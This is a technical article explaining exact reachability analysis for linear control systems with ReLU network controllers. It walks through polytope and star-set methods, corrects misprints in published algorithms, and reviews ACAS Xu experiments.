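# Exact reachability analysis of control systems with ReLU neural network controllers, using polytopes and star sets

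## The control loop and its reachable sets

A neural network controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. At regular intervals it reads the system's state, such as a car's speed and distance from an obstacle, and outputs a control input, such as an acceleration. Reachability analysis computes all the states the system can reach from a given set of starting states. Engineers use the result to check safety. If no reachable state is a collision, no run of the modelled system from those starting states contains one. For most systems, programs can only estimate the reachable set, but for a linear system controlled by a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs, a common building block of neural networks), they can compute it exactly as a finite collection of flat-sided shapes.

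### The plant and the controller

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The simplest useful model of a plant is linear and moves in discrete steps:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

Here x(k) is the state vector at step k, u(k) is the control input, and A and B are fixed matrices. The controller sets u(k) = F(x(k)), where F is the function that the network computes. In one control cycle, the controller reads the state and outputs a control input, and the plant moves to its next sampled state.

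Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, used a plant of this kind for a braking car. The state is the distance d to an obstacle and the speed v, the control input u is the acceleration, and a cycle lasts 1/15 of a second:

d(k+1) = d(k) − v(k)/15

v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k)/15

A car that is 97 m away and travelling at 25.5 m/s, with a control input of −3 m/s², is 95.3 m away and travelling at 25.3 m/s one cycle later.

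The network F consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a fixed bias, and passes the sum z through an activation function. For a ReLU this function is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In matrix form, a ReLU layer maps its input v to max(0, Wv + b), where W holds the weights, b holds the biases, and the maximum is taken entry by entry. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so that the control input can be negative.

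A ReLU has only two modes. It is on when its input is positive and then passes the input through; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The record of which neurons are on and which are off is the activation pattern. Fix the pattern, and every max in the network disappears. For a network with one hidden layer, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Then

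F(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

For a fixed activation pattern, the network's output F(x) is a matrix times x plus a constant vector, so it is affine in x. Extra layers add factors to the matrix product, but the function is still affine. A network has finitely many activation patterns, so F is piecewise affine with finitely many pieces.

The patches have straight edges, because "this neuron is on" is a linear inequality in x as long as the earlier layers keep their pattern. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, give a small example with two inputs and three neurons, whose sums before the ReLU are

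α: 2.3x₁ − 1.9x₂ + 0.6

β: −0.9x₁ − 0.7x₂ + 4.8

γ: 3x₂ − 5

At the point (1, 1) the sums are 1.0, 3.2 and −2, so α and β are on and γ is off. The same affine function applies at every point where the sums have these signs. Three neurons could have 2³ = 8 patterns, but only seven occur here because the three neurons are never all off. If γ is off, x₂ is at most 5/3, and if β is off as well, x₁ has to be above 4, where α is on. Where two patches meet, some neuron's sum is zero and both affine functions give the same output, so each patch can include its own edge without contradiction.

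### Reachable sets and the safety question

Let X(0) be the set of allowed initial states. The reachable set X(k) is the set of states the loop can be in at cycle k after starting in X(0). The reachable set over the interval from cycle 0 to cycle k is the union of X(0) through X(k). The user specifies an unsafe set, such as all states with a distance of zero or less. The loop is safe over the interval if and only if the interval's reachable set and the unsafe set share no state. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) defines closed-loop safety this way, and the later work on star sets keeps the same idea.

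In a simple example, the plant has two state variables, x₁, which never changes, and x₂, which takes the value of the last control input. The controller has a single neuron, u = max(0, x₁). The initial states have x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 0. After one cycle, the states with negative x₁ lie on the flat segment from (−1, 0) to (0, 0), and the rest lie on the sloping segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). X(1) is therefore a bent line with one straight piece for each activation pattern. It is not convex, because the straight line between its two ends runs outside it. Further cycles do not change it.

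### Polytopes and linear programs

To compute with sets of infinitely many states, a program needs a finite description of them. The usual choice is the polytope, a bounded set with flat sides. Wetzlinger, Kotsev and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of Polyhedral Operations in CORA 2024*, describe both of its standard forms as they appear in CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis. The inequality form is the set of all x with Hx ≤ g, where each row of H and g is one linear inequality. The corner form lists points v₁ to vₘ, and the polytope is every weighted average of them, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. (A polyhedron is the same kind of object without the requirement that it be bounded. Much of this literature uses the two words loosely.)

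The triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1) is a polytope in corner form. Its inequality form is x₂ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₂ ≤ (x₁ + 1)/2. The better form depends on the operation. Substituting (0, 0.3) into the three inequalities shows that the point lies in the triangle. To apply an affine function to the triangle, one maps the three corners and takes all weighted averages of the results. To intersect two polytopes in inequality form, one combines their lists of inequalities. Switching between the forms takes the most computation, because one can be much larger than the other. For example, a ten-dimensional cube has 20 inequalities and 1,024 corners.

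Applying an affine function to a polytope gives another polytope, and so does cutting it with a linear inequality. These are the only two operations that a ReLU network and a linear plant require. A union of polytopes need not be a polytope, as the bent line shows, so programs store a reachable set as a list of polytopes and handle each one separately. This is exact because the image of a union is the union of the images.

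Most questions about a polytope in inequality form can be answered by solving a linear program (LP), which minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. LPs can be solved in time polynomial in the number of variables and inequalities. A solver checks whether a polytope is empty by looking for a point that satisfies all its inequalities. It checks whether the polytope intersects an unsafe polytope by looking for a point that satisfies the inequalities of both.

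LPs can also be used to find the range of a neuron's input over a set. Take the three neurons above and the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. The input of α runs from −3.6 to 4.8, that of β from 3.2 to 6.4, and that of γ from −8 to −2. These ranges can be computed by hand for a square, but a general polytope requires two LPs per neuron. Over this square, β is always on and γ is always off. Only α is a splitting neuron, meaning that its input can have either sign, so the analysis must cut the set in two. Therefore, only two of the seven patterns occur over this square.

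### What simulation, exact sets and over-approximations can prove

A simulation follows one starting state, so a single trajectory that enters the unsafe set proves the loop unsafe, but even a thousand that avoid it don't prove that the rest will. In the toy loop, suppose the unsafe set is the strip with x₁ between 0.52 and 0.58 and x₂ at least 0.5. Simulations that start with x₁ at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on miss the strip, landing at points such as (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6), but one that starts with x₁ = 0.55 enters it.

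Simulations can miss violations in large models too. In conference slides, Bak (2017) described a 271-dimensional model of the International Space Station whose safety specification came from simulations. Reachability analysis with the tool Hylaa found a previously unknown violation of that specification.

*Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014), a tutorial, likens the set-based computation to an exhaustive simulation that runs breadth-first. The program advances all the states together, one step at a time, rather than finishing one trajectory before starting the next. An exact reachable set contains every reachable state and no others. The loop is therefore safe if this set doesn't intersect the unsafe set, and if the two do intersect, some allowed initial state leads to an unsafe one. The set is exact only for the equations used, so if A and B describe the car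 badly, it may not match the states the real car can reach.

An over-approximation contains every reachable state and possibly others. It can prove that a system is safe, because if it misses the unsafe set then so does the exact reachable set inside it, but it cannot prove that a system is unsafe. For example, the convex hull of the bent line X(1), the smallest convex set that contains it, is the triangle from the previous section. If the unsafe set is the box with x₁ between −0.1 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.25 and 0.4, the triangle overlaps it, so the over-approximation cannot show whether X(1) reaches the box. The exact set shows that it does not, because the bent line never rises above 0.1 within the box's range of x₁.

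Xiang and colleagues encountered this in their example, a plant that alternates between two linear modes under a network with four hidden neurons. They took the convex hull at every cycle to reduce computation. Through cycle 5, the hulls did not touch the unsafe square, which proved the loop safe up to that point. When the analysis ran to cycle 10, the hulls overlapped the square, although none of 400 simulated trajectories entered it. Such a result doesn't establish whether the loop is safe, so a verification tool has to report it as undecided. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) present NNV, a MATLAB toolbox that handles such an overlap by running simulations to look for a real counterexample, and returns "unknown" if it finds none.

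### Origins, and the conditions for exactness

The method was first applied to networks on their own. In *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) showed that if the input set of a ReLU network is a union of polyhedra, so is its output set, and gave a layer-by-layer procedure for computing it. Their test network had seven hidden layers of seven neurons with random weights. Its exact output set was a union of 1,250 polyhedra, and all 8,000 outputs sampled as a check fell inside it. The 2018 paper put such a network in a loop with a plant.

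Xiang and colleagues described the loop algorithm without convex hulls as exact. Tran and colleagues objected that the polytope approach does not record which control input belongs to which state. In the toy loop, pairing every state with every control input would turn the bent line into a full rectangle. They used star sets instead, in which each point is a centre plus a linear combination of basis vectors, and the same coefficients determine both the state and its control input. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had already developed the star-set method for networks alone in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. More recently, *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exact sets for loops with recurrent ReLU networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next.

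Exact reachability analysis requires piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, leaky ReLU and the saturating linear function. Sigmoid and tanh don't qualify because they are smooth curves. The plant must also be linear or piecewise linear, so that it too maps polytopes to finite unions of polytopes. For nonlinear plants with neural controllers, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes exact computation as intractable in general and uses over-approximations instead.

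Time must be discrete, so the reachable sets contain only the sampled states and leave out those in between. The braking car at 25.5 m/s travels 1.7 m between two samples.

The last condition is a bound on the number of cycles. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved that the problem is undecidable without one, meaning no algorithm can correctly determine for every loop whether it ever reaches a given target set. Their proof uses a single initial state and a plant whose next state is just the control input, so the difficulty comes from repeating the cycle. In each cycle, a ReLU network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a minimal model of a computer. Deciding whether the loop reaches the target would then decide whether the machine halts, which is impossible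 in general.

In principle, the exact computation always finishes for a fixed number of cycles. A program that keeps adding cycles will eventually find an unsafe state if one is reachable. If none is reachable, the program can stop only when a new reachable set lies inside the earlier ones, as it does at cycle 2 of the toy loop, but this is not guaranteed to happen.

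## Computing the controller's exact output set with polytopes

The control set is the set of all control inputs the network can output for states in the current reachable set. A ReLU network is affine within each activation pattern, so a program can compute the control set exactly by cutting the reachable set into one piece per pattern and mapping each piece with that pattern's affine function. In practice, the program works layer by layer, using the output polytopes of each layer as input to the next.

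### One polytope for each activation pattern

The 2017 and 2018 papers by Xiang and colleagues both build the method from a single layer. Take a ReLU layer with n neurons, weights W and biases θ, and let the input polytope V be the set of all v with Hv ≤ g. Write an activation pattern as a vector q of ones (on) and zeros (off), and let Q be the diagonal matrix with q on its diagonal, which the previous section called D. The inputs v that produce the pattern q are the points of V where

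(I − Q)(Wv + θ) ≤ 0

Q(Wv + θ) ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix. The factor I − Q keeps the rows of the neurons that are off, and Q keeps the rows of those that are on. With the constants moved to the right, these inputs form a polytope V_q in inequality form:

Hv ≤ g

(I − Q)Wv ≤ −(I − Q)θ

−QWv ≤ Qθ

Each neuron adds one nontrivial inequality to the original list, and the remaining rows reduce to 0 ≤ 0. An LP solver then looks for a point that satisfies all the inequalities. If there is none, the pattern never occurs over V and the program discards it.

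If V_q is not empty, the program maps it. A neuron that is on outputs its own entry of Wv + θ, and a neuron that is off outputs zero, so on this piece the layer computes

y = Q(Wv + θ)

The layer's output set is the union of these images over all 2ⁿ vectors q. The union is exact because every v in V lies in at least one piece and every point in the union is the output of some v in V. Xiang and colleagues treat the all-off and all-on patterns as separate cases, but the same formula covers both, since Q = 0 gives the single point 0 and Q = I gives Wv + θ. A final layer without ReLUs needs only the map Wv + θ, with no cuts.

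For patterns in which some neurons are on and others off, the theorem in the 2018 paper gives the image as Wv + θ. It should be Q(Wv + θ), as Xiang and colleagues first write it in the proof. Anyone implementing the theorem has to restore Q, because without it a neuron that is off would pass on its negative input. The 2017 paper also omits Q, but this is probably just a misprint, because the sampled outputs in the 2017 test all fell inside the computed set. The 2018 paper also has θ instead of −θ in the inequalities for the all-off pattern, while the 2017 paper has the correct sign.

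The main weakness of this method is the number of patterns it has to try. For the 2017 test network, which had seven neurons per layer, the program had to try 128 patterns for every polytope entering a layer. In the worst case, the network's 49 hidden neurons could have produced 2⁴⁹ polytopes, about 560 trillion. Almost all the candidates were empty, and the number of polytopes grew only from 20 after the first layer to 1,250 at the end. The run took 1,238 seconds without parallel computing and 705 seconds on four cores. For a layer of 50 neurons, the program would have to try about 10¹⁵ patterns per polytope, even if only a few occurred.

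### Cutting one neuron at a time

*Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Tran, Musau and colleagues, 2019) replaced the enumeration with a sequence of cuts. The program first maps the whole input polytope by Wv + θ, so that each coordinate zᵢ of the result is the input of one neuron. Then, for each neuron i in turn, it cuts the set at zᵢ = 0. It leaves the part with zᵢ ≥ 0 unchanged and sets zᵢ to zero in the other part, which projects that part onto the plane zᵢ = 0. Both parts go on to the next neuron. The order of the neurons affects the intermediate sets but not the final one.

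Before cutting anything, the program uses LPs to find the range of every zᵢ over the mapped set. If zᵢ is never negative, it skips the neuron. If zᵢ is never positive, it projects the set without cutting it. Only the splitting neurons require a cut, so the work depends on how many of them there are and not on the width of the layer. (The printed algorithm has a misprint here too. Its condition for a cut requires the upper end of the range to be at most zero, when it should be above zero. A program that followed it literally would lose every set that straddles a neuron's boundary.)

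When a cut produces two polytopes, the program also checks whether one contains the other and deletes the smaller. An example from the paper shows why this is useful. Its hidden layer has three neurons, with inputs

z₁ = 2x₁ + 0.5

z₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 1

z₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5

Let x₁ and x₂ both range from 0 to 2. Neuron 1 is always on, and neurons 2 and 3 are each on for some inputs and off for others. Neuron 2 cannot be on while neuron 3 is off, because z₂ > 0 requires x₁ > 1 and z₃ < 0 requires x₁ < 0.5. That leaves three activation patterns, but the output set consists of only two polytopes. When neurons 2 and 3 are both off, the outputs are the points (z₁, 0, 0) with z₁ between 0.5 and 1.5. These points already form an edge of the polytope for the pattern in which only neuron 2 is off, so the program can drop them.

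The polytopes entering a layer don't depend on each other, so different cores can process them at the same time. Tran and colleagues tried this on networks that classify handwritten digits, with seven of the 784 pixels allowed to vary. Using four cores instead of one reduced the time from 685 to 223 seconds for a network of 250 neurons, but only from 244 to 142 seconds for one of 141 neurons. A network with 1,000 neurons in two layers exceeded the ten-minute limit on both one core and two. Parallel computing helps most in the later layers, where there are more polytopes to divide among the cores. The last two layers usually accounted for more than half of the total time, because they receive the most polytopes and each of those has the most inequalities.

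### A worked layer

The 2018 paper's example has a hidden layer of four neurons that reads a two-dimensional state. The initial states fill the box in which v₁ and v₂ both lie between −1 and 1. Over a box, the range of a neuron's input is the bias plus or minus the sum of the absolute weights, so no LP is necessary:

| Neuron | Input | Range over the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.4949v₁ − 0.4273v₂ − 0.1971 | −1.1193 to 0.7251 |
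| 2 | −0.6112v₁ − 0.5277v₂ − 0.2435 | −1.3824 to 0.8954 |
| 3 | −0.4287v₁ − 0.5161v₂ + 0.9452 | 0.0004 to 1.8900 |
| 4 | 0.0585v₁ − 0.3319v₂ + 0.3945 | 0.0041 to 0.7849 |

Neurons 3 and 4 are always on, neuron 3 by a margin of only 0.0004. Neurons 1 and 2 are each on for some inputs and off for others. This leaves 4 of the 16 activation patterns, one for each on/off combination of neurons 1 and 2.

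Setting each of the two inputs to zero and solving for v₁ gives the boundaries:

neuron 1: v₁ = −0.39826 − 0.86341v₂

neuron 2: v₁ = −0.39840 − 0.86338v₂

Each neuron is on to the left of its boundary. The two lines are almost the same, and they don't cross until v₂ is nearly 6, far outside the box. Within the box, neuron 1's boundary is always slightly to the right. This leaves three non-empty pieces:

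- Both neurons are on in a triangle with corners near (−1, −1), (0.465, −1) and (−1, 0.697), which covers about 31% of the box.
- Both are off in a five-sided region that covers almost all of the rest.
- Neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off in a strip between the two lines. It is about 2.2 long and 0.0001 wide.

The remaining combination, with neuron 1 off and neuron 2 on, does not occur because no point in the box lies to the right of the first line and to the left of the second.

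The neuron-by-neuron version finds the same pieces with three cuts. It cuts the box at neuron 1's boundary, then cuts both parts at neuron 2's. One of the four resulting pieces is empty. The ranges in the table don't show this, because neuron 2 splits the box but not the part where neuron 1 is off, so the program still has to check whether each new piece is empty.

The program computes the layer's output by applying Q(Wv + θ) to each piece. On the triangle, Q is the identity, and the corners map to approximately (0.725, 0.895, 1.890, 0.668), (0, 0, 1.262, 0.754) and (0, 0, 1.014, 0.105). On the five-sided region, the first two outputs are zero. At its corner (1, 1), for example, the neurons' inputs are −1.1193, −1.3824, 0.0004 and 0.1211, so the output is (0, 0, 0.0004, 0.1211). Under the theorem as printed, the output would be the four inputs unchanged, including two negative values, which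 a ReLU cannot produce.

The sign error in the all-off test would also make the output set wrong here. The corner (1, 1) satisfies all four inequalities with θ on the right-hand side, so a program using them would include the case where all four neurons are off. This would add the point (0, 0, 0, 0) to the output set, although neurons 3 and 4 are never off.

### Emptiness tests and tolerances

LP solvers usually work with rounded numbers and accept a point that violates an inequality by up to a small tolerance. This makes no difference for most pieces, but the two thin cases in the worked layer show how it can cause errors in each direction.

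The pattern with neuron 1 off and neuron 2 on is empty because, over the part of the box where neuron 1's input is at most zero, the largest possible input to neuron 2 is −0.00007. That margin is so small that a solver with a tolerance of 0.0001 would report that the pattern contains a point. The program would then carry a nonexistent piece through every later layer. This wastes time and may add a few points to the set that the network cannot output, but it doesn't remove any real outputs.

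Losing the strip would be worse, because the computed set would then lack outputs that the network can produce, and a safety proof based on it would not cover them. This can happen because some programs discard polytopes that are too thin, for instance by computing the radius of the largest ball that fits inside. For the strip this radius is about 0.00006, so a threshold of 0.0001 would remove it. The error in this layer would be tiny, since neuron 1 outputs at most 0.00008 on the strip and every lost output lies within 0.0001 of one that remains. But later layers and an unstable plant can enlarge the error.

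Sampling would probably miss the mistake, because the strip covers only about 1/17,000 of the box. A grid with a step of 0.1, the spacing Xiang and colleagues used for their simulated trajectories, has no points in the strip.

The strip may not have existed in the network that Xiang and colleagues ran. They printed the weights to four decimals, and neuron 2's input is 1.235 times neuron 1's minus about 0.0001. Rounding each weight and bias by up to 0.00005 can change that last term by more than its own size. With the unrounded weights, the strip could have neuron 2 on and neuron 1 off, or the lines could cross inside the box and all four on/off combinations could occur. The output set is therefore exact for the network with the printed numbers, and a program computes it only up to its tolerances unless it uses exact fractions, which is slower.

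### Why mapping a polytope is expensive

Cutting a polytope in inequality form takes little computation, because it only adds a row to H. Mapping the polytope also takes little computation, but only if the map is invertible. If y = Mv + c and M is invertible, then v = M⁻¹(y − c), and the image is the set of all y with HM⁻¹(y − c) ≤ g. It has as many inequalities as the original polytope.

ReLU networks rarely have such a map. Every neuron that is off puts a row of zeros into M = QW, and a layer with fewer neurons than inputs maps a set into fewer dimensions. The program then has to eliminate the variables that disappear. For example, suppose a map keeps only x₂ from the triangle in the previous section, which is defined by x₂ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₂ ≤ (x₁ + 1)/2. The last two inequalities require 2x₂ − 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂. Some x₁ satisfies this exactly when 2x₂ − 1 ≤ x₂, or x₂ ≤ 1. Since x₂ ≥ 0 as well,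 the image is the interval from 0 to 1.

This procedure, called Fourier–Motzkin elimination, combines every lower bound on the eliminated variable with every upper bound. The triangle had one of each. With 20 of each, the procedure produces 400 new inequalities, most of which are usually redundant. The program has to solve more LPs to find and remove the redundant ones before it eliminates the next variable.

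The alternative is to convert the inequalities to corners, map the corners and convert back. Mapping the corners is trivial, but both conversions can be slow because either form can be much larger than the other. A ten-dimensional cube has 20 inequalities and 1,024 corners. In the other direction, the 20 points at distance 1 from the origin along the axes of ten-dimensional space are the corners of a polytope that needs 1,024 inequalities.

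The polytope method has to convert between two forms in every layer, because it needs inequalities for the cuts and vertices for the maps and projections. In their paper on the NNV toolbox, Tran and colleagues identify the affine maps and these repeated conversions as the main obstacles to using the method on larger networks.

### Results on the ACAS Xu networks

Researchers usually test these methods on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The networks were trained to replace a large lookup table that converts sensor readings into advisories, such as a strong right turn. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The experiments don't include a model of the aircraft's motion.

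Tran and colleagues first ran the neuron-by-neuron method on six combinations of a network and a safety property, using four cores. All six proved safe. The output sets consisted of 16 to 345 polytopes, and the runs took between 249 and 4,638 seconds. Checking the output sets against the unsafe region took at most three seconds, so nearly all the time went into computing them. The run that ended with only 16 polytopes still took four minutes, so the computation can be slow even when the output set contains few polytopes.

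The polytope method ran faster on more cores but still often timed out. In the paper that introduced their faster star-set method, Tran and colleagues ran the polytope method on 90 cores of a cloud computer with a one-hour limit. It timed out in 7 of 17 cases and took between 233 and 2,759 seconds in the other ten. One network, tested on the same property in both experiments, took 2,138 seconds on four cores and 233 seconds on 90. That is about nine times as fast with about 22 times as many cores, though the processors also differed. For the NNV paper, the researchers returned to a four-core desktop computer and all 45 networks. The polytope method timed out on most of them, and they left it out of the comparison.

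Polytopes can still be practical if the program stores more about each one. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) identifies the intersection of polytopes with the neurons' boundaries as a main difficulty and addresses it with the face lattice, which records all of a polytope's corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces, and which of them contain which others. To cut a polytope at zᵢ = 0, a program can check the sign of zᵢ at every corner and place a new corner on each edge whose ends have opposite signs. To apply an affine map, it only has to move the corners. This avoids the conversions, but the face lattice grows quickly with the dimension of the input set. A five-dimensional cube has 243 faces, counting its corners and the cube itself, and a ten-dimensional cube has 59,049.

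## Computing the same output set with star sets

Star sets also give the exact output set, but they avoid the polytope method's slow affine maps and conversions. A star set consists of a fixed polytope and a separate record of how the network has transformed it.

### Definition and basic operations

A star set, or star, has three parts: a centre c, a matrix V whose columns v₁ to vₘ are the basis vectors, and a predicate P. The predicate is a list of linear inequalities Cα ≤ d on m numbers α₁ to αₘ, the predicate variables. The star ⟨c, V, P⟩ contains every point

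x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ = c + Vα, where Cα ≤ d

Any polytope Hx ≤ g is also a star, with c = 0, V the identity matrix, C = H and d = g. The predicate variables are then the coordinates of x.

An affine map changes only the centre and the basis vectors:

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α

The image of ⟨c, V, P⟩ is therefore ⟨Wc + b, WV, P⟩. Computing it takes two matrix multiplications, and W does not have to be invertible. The previous section projected the triangle x₂ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ x₁, x₂ ≤ (x₁ + 1)/2 onto its second coordinate by eliminating x₁. With stars, the projection has centre 0, basis matrix [0 1] and the same three inequalities, written in α₁ and α₂. The program doesn't have to eliminate any variables, but it does have to solve two LPs to find that the result is the interval from 0 to 1.

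To cut a star with a half-space hx ≤ g, where h is a row vector, substitute c + Vα for x:

(hV)α ≤ g − hc

The program adds this row to P and leaves c and V unchanged. A star is empty exactly when no α satisfies P, and the program can check this with one LP.

The drawback of a star is that testing whether it contains a point requires solving an LP to find out whether some α produces that point. For a polytope in inequality form, one can substitute the point into the inequalities.

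### One ReLU step on a square

Tran and colleagues illustrate the ReLU step on the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. As a star, the square has centre (0, 0), the identity matrix as V, and the predicate −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. To apply a ReLU to x₁, the program cuts the square at x₁ = 0:

- The right half gets the extra row −α₁ ≤ 0. The ReLU doesn't change these points, so c and V stay the same.
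- The left half gets the extra row α₁ ≤ 0. The ReLU sets x₁ to zero, so the program replaces the first row of c and the first row of V with zeros. The half-square becomes the segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1).

The points on the segment no longer depend on α₁, but the predicate still requires −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 0. These inequalities identify the inputs that the ReLU moved onto the segment.

Applying a ReLU to x₂ cuts both stars again and gives four:

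| Inputs | Outputs |
| --- | --- |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | the square with corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | the point (0, 0) |

The small square contains the other three stars, so the output set is that square. The polytope method would delete those three stars, but the star algorithm keeps them.

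### The algorithm for a whole layer

For each star that enters a layer, the program does the following:

1. It maps the star by Wx + b, so that each coordinate is the input of one neuron.
2. It finds the range of every coordinate i by minimising and maximising cᵢ + Vᵢα subject to Cα ≤ d, where Vᵢ is row i of V. This takes two LPs per neuron.
3. It skips every neuron whose input is never negative.
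4. It goes through the remaining neurons one by one. If a neuron's input is never positive, the program sets row i of c and V to zero. If the input can have either sign, the program cuts every star it has at that point and flattens the negative part.

As with polytopes, different cores can process different stars at the same time.

After the first step for the previous section's example layer, c is the bias vector (−0.1971, −0.2435, 0.9452, 0.3945), V is the 4 × 2 weight matrix, and P still constrains α₁ and α₂ to lie between −1 and 1. For the piece with neurons 1 and 2 both off, the program adds two rows to P and sets the first two rows of c and V to zero. The resulting set lies in four-dimensional space and is described by six inequalities in two variables. At α = (1, 1), the output is (0, 0, 0.0004, 0.1211), as before.

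The published pseudocode computes the ranges only once, before the first cut, and doesn't test the new stars for emptiness, so in the worked layer it would keep the empty fourth piece as a star. An implementation should add an emptiness test or recompute the ranges after each cut.

Tran and colleagues give a worst case of 2^N output stars for a network with N neurons, since each neuron can double the number. Each neuron adds at most one inequality to a star, so the number of inequalities per star grows at most linearly with N, and the number of variables stays the same. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons. If the input set is a box, each LP has five variables and at most 310 inequalities, plus those of the unsafe set. In theory there could be 2³⁰⁰ stars, or about 10⁹⁰, but when Tran and colleagues ran all 45 networks for the NNV paper, the number ranged from 88 to 70,631 for one safety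 property and from 157 to 19,143 for another.

### Finding every input that violates a property

None of these steps adds or renames a predicate variable, so the same α gives an input when used with the centre and basis of the first star, and the corresponding output when used with those of the last star.

Suppose the input star is ⟨c, V, P⟩, one of the output stars is ⟨cᵢ, Vᵢ, Pᵢ⟩, and the unsafe outputs are those with Uy ≤ w. The program adds the rows (UVᵢ)α ≤ w − Ucᵢ to Pᵢ to form P̄ᵢ. If no α satisfies P̄ᵢ, this output star is safe. Otherwise, ⟨c, V, P̄ᵢ⟩ contains exactly the inputs that lead to an unsafe output in this star. The union of these input sets over all the output stars is the complete set of inputs that violate the property.

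In the square example, let an output be unsafe if y₁ ≥ 0.5 and y₂ ≤ 0. The segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) contains unsafe outputs, and its predicate gives the inputs that produce them, a rectangle with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 0. In the small square's star, only the upper edge of that rectangle, where x₂ = 0, produces unsafe outputs. The other two stars are safe because y₁ is always zero in them. If the program had deleted the segment because the small square contains it, it would have found only that edge. The extra stars are therefore worth keeping if one wants to know the unsafe inputs as well as the outputs.

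Tran and colleagues tried this on an ACAS Xu network and a property it violates. Of the 421 output stars, 60 reached the unsafe region, and the program used those 60 to construct the complete set of violating inputs in about a second. Random simulation is usually enough to find a single violating input.

### Replacing the cuts with triangles

Tran and colleagues also give a faster version that never cuts a star, so each layer outputs only one. For a splitting neuron with input x between l and u, the program adds a new predicate variable for the output y and requires

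y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

In the xy-plane, these inequalities describe the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). For l = −1 and u = 1, this triangle is the convex hull of the bent line from earlier. The true outputs lie on its two lower edges, so the resulting star is an over-approximation.

The pseudocode has a misprint in the third inequality. In terms of the predicate variables it should be

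−(u/(u − l))Vᵢα + αₘ₊₁ ≤ u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l)

but the right-hand side appears as ul(1 − cᵢ)/(u − l). For x₁ on the square, this gives −0.5 instead of 0.5, and no point satisfies all the inequalities. A program that used it would get an empty output set, and so would report every property as safe. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, restate the rule correctly.

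Two older methods use looser shapes than the star's triangle. The zonotope method encloses the ReLU in a parallelogram, and the abstract-domain method keeps the triangle's upper edge but only one of its two lower edges. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU graph of a single neuron over its input range, but using one triangle per neuron may not give the smallest convex set for a whole layer. In the worked layer, neuron 2's input is always about 1.235 times neuron 1's, so the outputs have the same ratio. The triangles don't enforce this relation between the outputs. When both inputs are close to zero, they allow neuron 1 to output 0.44 while neuron 2 outputs 0.

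The approximate method solves fewer LPs than the exact method, but they are larger because every splitting neuron adds a variable and three inequalities to its single star. For ACAS Xu, these LPs could have 305 variables and 910 inequalities.

NNV also offers relaxed stars, which are looser than approximate stars. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), a relaxed star contains the approximate star, which contains the exact set. Zhang and Xu use triangles for only some of the neurons. They rank the neurons of all layers by triangle area, |l|u/2, and treat those with the largest areas exactly.

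### The ACAS Xu experiments of 2019 and 2020

The polytope method timed out on seven of the 17 ACAS Xu cases. Tran and colleagues also ran the exact star method on all 17, again with 90 cores. They ran Reluplex on the same cases, a solver that extends the simplex algorithm for LPs with rules for ReLUs. All 17 cases were safe.

The star method was 4 to 62 times faster than Reluplex, and 19 times faster on average. Most of this speedup came from running on multiple cores, which Reluplex didn't do. Tran and colleagues varied the number of cores in only one case. In that case, Reluplex took 653 seconds, and the star method took 790 seconds on one core, 80 on ten and 31 on 90.

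The comparison with polytopes is fairer because both methods ran on the same cores. Tran and colleagues report that stars were more than 70 times faster on average, but this figure includes cases where the polytope method timed out. In the ten cases without a timeout, stars were 36 to 80 times faster, with an average of about 50.

The approximate star method proved 14 of the 17 cases on a single core, usually in about six seconds. The abstract-domain method proved six and the zonotope method five.

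Networks with many inputs were much harder to analyse. Tran and colleagues also tested networks that classify handwritten digits, allowing all 784 pixels to vary slightly. For a network of 140 neurons, the exact method proved that changes of up to 0.0058 per pixel would not alter the classification, while the approximate method proved this only up to 0.0048. The exact method ran out of memory for larger changes, and it reached the one-hour limit on the networks with 250 or more neurons.

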